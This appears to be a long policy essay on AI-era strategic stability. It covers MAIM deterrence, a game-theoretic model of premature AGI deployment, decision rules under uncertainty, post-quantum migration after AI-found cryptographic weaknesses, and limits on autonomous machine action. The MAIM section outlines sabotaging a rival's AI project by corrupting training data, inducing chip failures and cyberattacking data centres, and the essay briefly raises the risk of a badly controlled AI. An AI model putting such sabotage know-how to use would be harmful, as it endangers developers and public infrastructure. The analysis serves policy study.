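The loss of 100 in the example stands for whatever a rival could do with its advantage. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines the term more strictly, requiring that the leader also be able to keep its position indefinitely. Some writers think superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could provide such a lead.

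*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for a new AI to give a country a decisive military advantage. The AI would have to improve military power very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement or interfere with it. It would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think a country might gain a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure without meeting the second condition, because the rival's nuclear forces would remain intact. A complete monopoly on power would require more, such as sensors that could find every missile submarine or a defence that could stop every missile.

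Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that any of this is possible. They say the possibility still matters because a government that believes its rival is about to gain such a lead may attack, whether or not the belief is correct.

Katzke and Futerman use this point against people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. Anyone who thinks the winner would dominate the world should expect the other side to think so too, and to consider attacking before the race is over. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rival did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could win. Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy unlikely to work because the project would be very large. A rival that thought it could win might be right, so the United States could still lose the race.

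### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments use this danger to restrain each other. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each side could destroy the other. If one country makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, so a country that expects sabotage has less reason to try. The rivals have a reason to act because the country would threaten them if it kept control of its AI and threaten everyone if it lost control.

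A government would start by spying on the developers. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make the chips fail more often. If it escalated further, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, then physically attack the buildings, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a country could protect itself by building underground, which would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and would still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

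In their view, this is already the situation between the leading AI powers, but governments should work to keep it stable by making clear which actions would bring which response, building large data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

Secret sabotage runs into the problem Green and Long describe. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which gives a saboteur cover. But a victim that thinks its software has a bug will fix the bug and carry on. To deter the victim, the saboteur has to prove it has access, and the victim can then look for the way in and close it. A government can avoid this problem only if it has many ways in or can use force openly.

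*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the political scientist Michael Mazarr, restates several other objections to MAIM that he and two colleagues at RAND had raised. One is that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Another is that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, or have an obvious point at which to attack. A country that moved fast enough might also finish before anyone could stop it. Mazarr expects the result to be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also argues that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because mutual assured destruction kept the peace by ensuring that neither side could gain from striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides would be constantly ready to strike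 first.

The objection about credibility is stronger for missiles than for cyberattacks. A British government test in which AI models broke into a simulated company network suggests that cyberattacks may become easier, although no security team was defending that network. Nobody has shown that such attacks could stop a large AI project for long. The objection about knowledge is harder to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues want more spying and perhaps inspections, carried out by AI systems, that would reveal no secrets. For now, outsiders cannot say how many months separate the best American and Chinese models.

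Hendrycks and a co-author, Adam Khoja, later wrote in a reply to critics that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them" (quoted by Patell and Guest). If that is true, a country has a strong reason to want some means of stopping a rival, though it would still have to decide when to use it.

Mazarr would rather make a rival's lead less frightening. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country an absolute advantage. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, stay roughly level, and above all make their societies harder to damage. In the earlier example, if better defences cut the loss from a rival's advantage from 100 to 40, an attack that set the attacker back 20 would look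 worthwhile only if the chance of that loss were above 50 percent, instead of 20 percent.

Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly AI will improve. If progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, sabotage would be dangerous and mostly unnecessary, but if it is sudden, rivals may not keep promises they made beforehand. Hiding and dispersing AI facilities to protect them, as Mazarr proposes, could also undermine another part of the plan by making it harder for a rival to see that it had nothing to fear.

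### A model in which both sides deploy too early

A country that fears a rival's AI might rush to deploy its own instead of attacking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025, revised May 2026) models two identical countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people can. The first to deploy gets almost all the benefits. Waiting allows more safety research, which makes the AI more likely to be safe. If it is unsafe, the catastrophe hurts both countries equally, whichever one deployed it.

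Let *V* be the value of safe AGI, *D* the damage each country suffers in a catastrophe, *I* the cost of deployment and *π* the chance that the AI is safe. If the loser gets none of the benefits, then

*payoff from going first = πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*payoff from going second = −(1 − π)D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Going first is better whenever *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

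Suppose that *V* is 100, *D* is 1,000, *I* is 10 and the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Going first gives 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and going second gives −200. Each country therefore prefers to go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". With the other figures unchanged, it covers every value of AGI (*V*) between 12.5 and 262.5. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the region would grow, because its upper end would rise to 512.5 and its lower end would stay the same.

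Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, in which a country that holds back can expect to survive, so it has more reason to wait the more destructive a war would be. In the AGI race, holding back does not protect a country from a rival's mistake.

A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, going first lowers its expected loss by a further 100.

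The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival will deploy if the country does not. If neither deploys, both get zero. With the original figures, going first therefore beats waiting only if the chance that the rival will deploy is above 65 percent. If the damage from a catastrophe doubles, that threshold rises to 82.5 percent. A worse catastrophe can therefore deter both countries, provided each thinks the other might hold back. Tan treats the race as already under way and contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the countries choose whether to race. In that model, they can cooperate when the harm from unsafe AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

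When capabilities are hidden, a country can't easily tell whether its rival is about to deploy. Tan argues that this uncertainty makes countries deploy sooner, but only verbally, since the equations contain no term for it. The claim is plausible if officials assume the worst about a laboratory they can't see into, because that could push their estimate above 65 percent. Officials who assumed that the rival was far behind would do the opposite.

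Better information would not always slow the race either. According to Tan, a country that knows its rival is years away can take its time over safety, but one that learns its rival has nearly finished may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore wants countries to combine monitoring with an agreement to share the benefits. With the figures above, the loser would have to receive about 49 percent to remove the pressure to deploy too early. That is a lot to ask of a country that expects to win.

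### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the leading country could make an attack on itself less likely. They write about the United States, which they think has some chance of developing powerful AI well before anyone else. Under their strategy of restraint, the United States would decide not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if its AI made that easy, and would try to convince them of this in advance.

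Making the promise believable is difficult. Suppose a government would lose 50 points' worth of reputation by breaking its word. That loss may be enough to make it keep a trade deal, but not enough to stop it from dominating its rivals if it would gain 1,000 points by doing so. A government that planned to break the promise could behave well until it was strong enough to break it. Even a sincere promise might not last, because new leaders may want different things and current ones may change their minds once they have that power.

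Patell and Guest discuss two kinds of remedy. Costly signals ensure that the United States would suffer for breaking its promise or show that it is willing to make sacrifices to keep it. What they call foreclosure guarantees would make domination very difficult or impossible, whatever later leaders wanted. They admit that some of the more effective measures depend on technology that does not exist yet.

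However, restraint may not have to be fully convincing. To justify an attack, an adversary has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy the adversary's independence. Suppose it puts these chances at 60, 70 and 60 percent, each assuming that the previous ones are true. Multiplying them gives about 25 percent, above the 20 percent threshold in the earlier example. If American behaviour halves the last figure to 30 percent, the total falls below 13 percent and an attack no longer looks worthwhile. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not completely reassure an adversary that was certain of all three.

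They also answer two objections. The first is that this would be a concession to adversaries. They reply that the United States would benefit most from avoiding a war, and that at times during the Cold War it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning. The second is that companies, not the government, are building the most powerful AI, but foreign governments may not see much difference. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

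### Reasons to doubt that preventive war would follow

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, accept that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but they give several reasons why this might not happen over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could destroy it. The two leading AI powers also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war with the other over work that looks harmless.

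The first of these reasons may not last, because officials will find AI harder to dismiss as they see it do more. The danger of nuclear retaliation will remain, but it did not stop the United States from risking nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take such a risk again if its rival were about to gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

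That improvement would begin inside a laboratory, where outsiders might mistake ordinary progress for the start of something much faster, or fail to notice the faster progress when it began. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is a more visible source of risk. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Such a war could begin without either government having decided to attack the other's AI programme.

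## Choosing a plan that works across a range of adversary capabilities

A planner who can't find out whether a rival has a hidden capability must still decide how much to spend defending against it. Planners can use several rules to make this choice, and different rules can lead to different plans even when the figures are the same.

Suppose a government fears that a rival has a secret way to disable its military satellites. It could wait and spend nothing. It could choose a staged defence, buying some spare satellites now and designing the rest so that factories can build them later. Or it could choose a full defence and replace the whole network at once. Each loss below is the cost of the plan plus the damage the government expects from an attack.

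| Plan | Loss if the rival lacks the capability | Loss if the rival has it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Staged defence | 15 | 55 |
| Full defence | 40 | 45 |

The staged defence costs 15 and would leave 40 of damage. The full defence costs 40 and would leave only 5.

### Expected loss

A planner who is willing to put a probability, *p*, on the rival having the capability can compare average losses:

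*expected loss = (1 − p) × loss if the rival lacks it + p × loss if the rival has it*

At 10 percent, the expected loss is 10 for waiting, 19 for the staged defence and 40.5 for the full one. At 50 percent, the figures are 50, 35 and 42.5. Waiting and the staged defence have equal expected losses at 25 percent, and the staged and full defences at about 71 percent. Between those two points, the staged defence has the lowest expected loss.

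The planner therefore needs to know only whether the probability lies in that band. Two analysts who put it at 30 and 65 percent should both choose the staged defence. An estimate of 5 to 40 percent is less helpful because it includes the 25 percent threshold, but it still rules out the full defence and limits the loss from a wrong choice. Waiting is better by 12 at 5 percent, and the staged defence is better by 9 at 40 percent.

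### Worst case and regret

If nobody trusts the probabilities, the planner can choose the plan with the least bad worst result. The worst results are losses of 100, 55 and 45, so this rule selects the full defence. That makes sense if a loss of 55 would destroy the country and a loss of 45 would not. Otherwise the full defence is hard to justify, because compared with the staged one it reduces the loss by 10 if the rival has the capability and increases it by 25 if it doesn't.

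The statistician Leonard Savage described another rule in 1951, now known as minimax regret. A plan's regret is its loss minus the loss of the plan that would have been best, given what the rival turned out to have. The best plan would have been waiting, with a loss of 0, if the rival lacks the capability, and the full defence, with a loss of 45, if the rival has it.

| Plan | Regret if the rival lacks the capability | Regret if the rival has it | Largest regret |
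|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Staged defence | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Full defence | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The planner picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret, which is the staged defence. This rule needs no probabilities, and it measures how bad a decision could look at an inquiry, which officials care about.

The rule's weakness is that it ignores probabilities even when planners have good ones. If the chance that the rival had the capability were only 1 percent, waiting would have an expected loss of 1 and the staged defence 15.4, but the rule would still select the staged defence. The rule can also select a plan that never has the lowest expected loss. If the staged defence would lose 82 instead of 55 against a rival with the capability, its largest regret would be 37, still the smallest of the three. Yet whatever the probability that the rival had the capability, either waiting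 or the full defence would have a lower expected loss.

### Robust decision making

So far the example has treated the losses as known, but planners may be unsure about every figure in the table. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed in the early 2000s, is designed for that situation. Planners start with a plan and use a computer to test it under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, whereas they would usually agree on a forecast first and then look for the plan that suits it best. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to prevent them and test it again, aiming for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well in most of the combinations. The method can help planners who disagree about how likely a failure is, because they may still agree on what would cause it.

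Suppose the government will accept any plan that never does more than 20 worse than the best available. Only the staged defence passes. The planner then changes the figures to see when it would fail:

- If it runs 10 over budget, its losses rise to 25 and 65, and it fails because its regret against a rival without the capability is now 25.
- If the spare satellites turn out to be easy to disable as well, and the loss against a rival with the capability rises to 80, it fails with a regret of 35.
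- If an undefended attack would cost less than 61 instead of 100, the plan still passes, but it no longer has the lowest expected loss at any probability.

The planner now knows to negotiate a fixed price, test the spares and study how much damage an attack would do, all of which are easier than uncovering a rival's secrets.

But the computer can explore only the assumptions planners give it, and somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable. If the government had set the limit at 10 instead of 20, all three plans would have failed.

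### Adaptive plans

The staged defence leaves the government free to complete the network later. In an adaptive plan, officials decide beforehand which signpost, or observable event, would lead them to do so. Completing the network costs another 25 and, if the rival has the capability, reduces the damage from 40 to 5, a saving of 35. Completion is worthwhile only if the probability that the rival has the capability is above 25/35, or about 71 percent, the same threshold as before.

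This gives planners a way to test a signpost before they rely on it. Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that the rival has the capability, and that a certain kind of satellite fault would occur 60 percent of the time if it does and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. Seeing the fault would raise the probability to 75 percent, so the government should complete the network. If the fault occurred 30 percent of the time without the capability, instead of 20 percent, seeing it would raise the probability only to 67 percent and the government should still do nothing, so that signpost alone could never change the decision.

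An adaptive plan also needs enough time between the signpost and the attack. If completing the network takes three years and the attack comes one year after the signpost, the government still loses at least 55. The first stage should therefore include the slowest work, such as designing satellites and reserving rocket launches, even if other purchases would give more protection at first. A later government may also refuse to pay for the second stage. Setting the money aside at the start reduces that risk but gives up some of the saving.

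### Objections to these rules

The answers depend on which scenarios planners list. Suppose they add one in which the rival has a stronger weapon that would also disable most of the spares, with losses of 200 for waiting, 120 for the staged defence and 60 for the full one. The staged defence now has a largest regret of 60, so minimising the largest regret favours the full defence, which has a largest regret of 40. An air force that wants the full defence could get it by adding a severe enough scenario. Expected loss is harder to manipulate this way. If the new scenario had a 1 percent chance, it would shift the comparison between the two defences by only about 0.6 in favour of the full one.

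Adding a plan can have the same effect, even if nobody would choose the added plan. Suppose an adviser suggests a preventive attack, which would lose 70 if the rival lacked the capability and 5 if the rival had it. The attack's largest regret is 70, too high for it to be chosen under the rule. But it would be the best choice against a rival with the capability, so including it raises the staged defence's largest regret to 50. The full defence, whose largest regret is 40, becomes the recommended plan.

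Worst-case planning can also start an arms race. Suppose two governments each assume that the other secretly has 20 percent more missiles than it shows, and each builds enough every year to match the assumed number. After five years, both arsenals will be about two and a half times as large, although neither government wanted more than equality. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay by the technology theorist Eric Drexler, warns that one side's "reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression". Spare satellites are less alarming than missiles, but a nervous rival could still take them as preparation for war.

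Hedging costs money as well. A government that bought a staged defence against ten separate threats would spend 150, even if all ten were imaginary. Generous and colleagues describe a historical "deep reluctance" to pay for protection against threats that may never appear. For nuclear deterrence, they suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, including options that the United States once developed but chose not to deploy. These would not fail for the same reasons as its present forces. One such hedge could cover several unknown threats, so it is better value than a defence against a single imagined weapon. But it would also mean new nuclear or other strategic weapons, so the objection about arms races applies fully to it.

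### AGI Rideout

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a plan of this kind for the competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They worry about an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to build AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would prioritize avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and keeping as many options open as possible for later leaders. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

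The strategy calls mainly for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller draw inspiration from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The natural parallel is the second-strike force, because a country that can survive an attack has less reason to strike first.

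People who want the United States to race would object that the plan does badly in the scenario they fear most. If the first state to build AGI could dominate all the others, a resilient power grid and good countermeasures would not protect a state that lost the race. Frelinger and Mueller's plan is therefore robust only if a country can survive being behind for a while. Other readers may worry that, because Rideout does not restrict the pace of AI, it offers little protection if the danger comes from a badly controlled AI system rather than a rival's weapons.

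Drexler's earlier essay suggests a third difficulty, that a rival may see a programme to counter its weapons as an attempt to disarm it. Drexler agrees that no country can be confident of winning, but he would start with cooperation on safety standards, defensive uses of AI and methods of verification. He calls these "zero-regret options" because everyone is likely to benefit, which is harder to say of a counter-weapons programme. He also thinks uncertainty can restrain both sides, because a country that became sure it was losing might take desperate measures, possibly including nuclear ones.

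Rideout still has an advantage over plans that depend on sabotage or a decisive lead, because a government can make its data centres harder to attack without knowing how far ahead its rival is.

### Why encryption needs replacing

Governments and companies already face this kind of choice over encryption. Computers that have never communicated before use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and to check each other's identity. NCSC's *Next steps in preparing for post-quantum cryptography* lists the widely used methods that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break. They include RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms.

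No quantum computer can yet break the encryption in common use. But an adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it has a computer that can, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already recording them. Governments have therefore begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, new methods meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

### Mosca's inequality

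Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a simple test of whether an organisation is moving fast enough. There is a problem if

*years secrets must last + years migration takes > years until a break*

Suppose a government's secrets must last 10 years, replacing its encryption will take 7, and a rival will be able to break the old encryption in 12. The first two add up to 17, so the government is five years too slow. The rival will be able to read everything sent with the old encryption from year 2 to year 7 while it is still secret. A message sent in year 5, for example, will be only seven years old when the rival can read it, and should have stayed secret for three more years. Messages sent before year 2 will no longer need to be secret by then.

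The government can take more than two years to replace everything because each system has its own deadline, which is the time until the break minus the time its secrets must last. Systems that carry ten-year secrets have to change by year 2, those with five-year secrets by year 7, and those with one-year secrets by year 11. If the government starts with the longest-lived secrets, it may be able to take the full seven years without exposing anything.

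Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, have a later deadline because recording them today doesn't help attackers, who can't forge new ones until they can break the signature scheme. US policy follows the same sequence. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a June 2026 executive order requires the most important systems to have post-quantum protection for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish.

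### If a rival may already have the break

A rival that found a mathematical shortcut could keep it secret, so the time until a break may already be zero. Most discussions of the inequality assume instead that the break will be a public event, such as the announcement of a large quantum computer.

In that case, the rival can read everything the government sends during its seven-year migration, along with any recorded message from the past ten years that is still secret. New encryption can't protect those older messages. The government can only assume the rival has read them and respond by changing passwords, moving agents or rewriting war plans.

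If the government cuts its migration from seven years to three, it protects four more years of messages whether the break comes in year 12 or has already happened, so it doesn't need to know which is true. Further cuts help in both cases until the migration takes two years. Below that, they help only if the rival already has the break. If the break is at least 17 years away, the original timetable was fast enough.

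### The lattice findings of November 2026

A robust plan for encryption also has to allow for weaknesses in the replacement. Two of the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Their security depends on how hard it is to solve problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the standards more efficient but may give an attacker something to exploit.

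On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new attack on certain structured lattices, found by one of its unreleased AI models. Anthropic had shared the results with outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Their review, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), concludes that the attack does not threaten the current standards. It needs a large quantum computer, and breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations (the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms).

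The attack still matters to cryptographers because they had expected the number of steps in a quantum attack to rise very steeply as the grid grew, and the number in this one rises much more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that an older attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps, where *n* measures the size of the grid, and a newer one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ *n*)²). When *n* is 256, the older attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the newer one 2¹²⁸⁰, so the newer one is useless. When *n* is 8,192, the older attack takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the newer one 2³³⁸⁰, so the newer one is faster, though both are far from practical. The real standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, which limits how much this kind of improvement can weaken them.

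CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. More reassuringly, Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with an ordinary computer, and some of its results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

Britain's NCSC reached a similar view, judging that a practical attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer" (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). CIRG advised organisations to continue the migration to post-quantum cryptography, because delay would leave them with older encryption that a quantum computer could break far more easily.

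### The undisclosed discoveries

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic's publication, the NSA and two other US cyber offices disclosed a separate problem. They said in a joint statement that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Officials did not name the cryptography.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the new US standards. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

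Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the discoveries weaken the affected methods or break them completely, so outsiders looked for clues. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA told operators of its most sensitive networks to remove several methods that the government does not approve for those networks, and suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. In the guidance, the NSA did not say that anyone had broken the methods it wanted removed.

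*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects specialists' interpretations of this. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the list that the discovery may be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but added that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call a method broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is impractical. Matthew Prince, whose internet company Cloudflare received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

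If Valsorda is right, a rival would not need a quantum computer, and forecasts of when one will arrive would no longer determine the last term in Mosca's inequality. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which makes it more likely that somebody else has found them or soon will. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. A planner in another country has to ask the same question about every capable intelligence agency.

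### How the agencies responded

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian encryption standards, had only just finished its own timetable for moving users away from vulnerable methods, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, the October report deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, which means discouraging their use before an eventual ban. About six weeks after approving the report, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards but urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them, starting with high-risk systems. It also promised an earlier deadline for retiring the old methods.

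Britain's NCSC did not change the deadlines in its guidance, which give organisations until 2028 to find what needs replacing and make a plan, until 2031 for the most important upgrades and until 2035 for everything else. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to use it. Whitehouse also said that the deadlines "aren't optional" and that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 percent of British internet traffic.

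The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the NSA through classified channels, so its decision to keep the dates is weak evidence that the danger is not immediate. Officials may instead have doubted that organisations could move any faster. Anthropic and OpenAI chose a much shorter timetable, bringing their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. That may be realistic for companies that run mostly on recent software, but it would be much harder for a government with old equipment in ships and power stations.

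Moving quickly is also risky. Soghoian fears a rushed version of the Y2K upgrades, without the years of planning and testing, and warns that important systems could go down during the change. Vague warnings made matters worse, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged that week as investors tried to work out what the warnings meant. If officials had named the affected methods, organisations would have known which systems to replace first, but the information would also have shown attackers where to look.

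Soghoian also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down cryptography research at the AI companies and proposed a "first look" at any later findings. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Restrictions would also leave planners elsewhere with less evidence, because published attacks are one of the few signs of how fast the field is advancing.

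### Hybrids and replaceable parts

An organisation can protect itself without knowing which method will fail. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine methods that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a rival can break an elliptic curve and a 5 percent chance that it can break a lattice method. If the two are independent, the chance that it can break a hybrid of both is 1 percent. If the elliptic curve turns out to be broken already, the chance rises to 5 percent, which is no worse than using the lattice method alone. A hybrid needs some extra computing and more complicated software, but these drawbacks are small compared with the harm from picking the wrong method.

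CIRG also advises organisations to build systems in which they can replace one cryptographic method without rebuilding the rest, which specialists call cryptographic agility. It wants standards bodies to approve a wider range of methods to choose from. Agility is an adaptive plan that reduces the migration time in Mosca's inequality. Switching in one year instead of seven would let an organisation respond to the next discovery much sooner.

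Agility helps most with signatures, because forgeries stop working once everyone has switched. It helps less with long-lived secrets. Even if migration takes only one year, an organisation whose secrets must last ten years needs 11 years' notice of a break to keep all of them safe, and a rival that secretly finds a break will give no notice.

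## Deciding what machines may do without asking

When people may run out of time to act, planners have to decide beforehand which actions a machine may take on its own. The crew of a ship under missile attack has only seconds, for example, while an organisation replacing its encryption has years. For each action, planners can ask whether anyone could undo it, how much harm a mistake or a delay would do, and whether many systems could make the same mistake at once.

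| Action | Can people undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Cost of delay | Could many systems err together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a hacked computer | Yes, within minutes | Usually some lost work | High if the attack is spreading | Yes, if one program guards them all |
| Firing at an incoming missile | No | A wasted interceptor, or a friendly aircraft | Possibly the ship | Yes, if ships share tracking data |
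| Striking a target on land | No | Civilian deaths, perhaps a wider war | Low for a building, high for a launcher about to move | Yes, if the targets come from one database |
| Launching nuclear weapons | No | Catastrophic | Low for a country that can retaliate later, high for one that can't | Yes, if warning systems share a flaw |

Software can safely isolate most computers without asking, and no machine should launch nuclear weapons. Missile defence and strikes on land are harder to settle, because the harm from a wrong decision depends on what the target turns out to be.

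### Weighing mistakes against delay

If a human reviewer would catch every mistake, a machine should act without waiting only when

*chance it is wrong × cost of a mistake < chance it is right × cost of waiting*

Suppose an alarm about an infected computer is wrong 70 percent of the time. Isolating a healthy computer costs $500 in lost work, while leaving an infected one connected until a technician answers costs $50,000. Acting at once has an expected cost of $350, and waiting has an expected cost of $15,000. The software should isolate the computer even though the alarm is usually wrong.

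Suppose an air strike has a 2 percent chance of hitting the wrong place, which would cause a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from mistakes is 20. If the target is a missile launcher that will soon drive away and fire, causing a loss of 50, the expected loss from waiting is 49, so the calculation favours acting at once. If the same weapon, with the same error rate, is aimed at a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, the loss from waiting is perhaps 1, and a commander should insist on a review.

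The calculation can't settle whether a strike is lawful. Commanders are legally required to decide for themselves what is proportionate, as the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt explains in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023).

It also treats each mistake separately. Security software at a company with 10,000 computers might wrongly isolate an average of ten a day. If the mistakes are unrelated, staff reconnect about ten computers every day. If they all come from one flaw that appears once in 1,000 days, nothing goes wrong for almost three years, and then all 10,000 computers are isolated at once. The average is the same, but in the second case the company needs a limit on how many computers the software may isolate without a person's approval. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

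### Approval and veto

In the most cautious design, the machine proposes each action and waits for a person to approve it. This fails if the person answers too late or approves without checking. An attacker can cause both failures by raising more alarms than the reviewers can handle. If each alarm takes three minutes to review, 200 false ones give a single reviewer ten hours of work, and the real attack may be last in the queue.

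A faster design lets the machine act unless a supervisor stops it. The supervisor must then intervene before the action is complete, which is hard even for experienced people. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter while protecting an American carrier group in the Red Sea from Houthi missiles. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a network that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. Investigators found an "expectation and false belief" that this network and the ship's identification system were working.

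Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* recounts that the cruiser fired at two friendly jets between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The second missile missed by one or two plane lengths. At 11:25 a legal officer elsewhere in the group noticed friendly markings on a supposed enemy missile, and soon after, a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Although people decided to fire in this case, a supervisor would have been just as late to stop a machine.

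An enemy can also jam the link between a drone and its supervisor, so designers must choose whether the drone then stops or carries on. Making it stop gives the enemy an easy way to disable it, but letting it carry on allows the enemy to remove human control.

### Pre-authorised limits and US policy

People can set pre-authorised limits within which the machine may act, instead of approving each shot. A ship's captain might let the defences fire automatically at objects that are within 20 kilometres and approaching faster than 800 kilometres an hour, using no more than half of the ship's 40 interceptors. The captain makes these choices calmly, before any attack.

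An enemy who learns the limits can design an attack around them. A drone flying at 700 kilometres an hour would not trigger the defences. If the ship fires two interceptors at each target, ten fast decoys would use up the automatic allowance, and the crew would then have to approve every shot while under attack. Keeping the limits secret helps, but an enemy can discover them by sending a few drones and watching how the ship responds. Captains can make this harder by changing the limits often.

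Limits also need automatic enforcement, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit lacked.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in 2023, leaves room for this approach. Devitt quotes its definition of such a weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require approval of each attack. Most new autonomous weapons need a review by senior officials, but operator-supervised defences that protect ships and bases against attacks too fast for a crew to handle are exempt.

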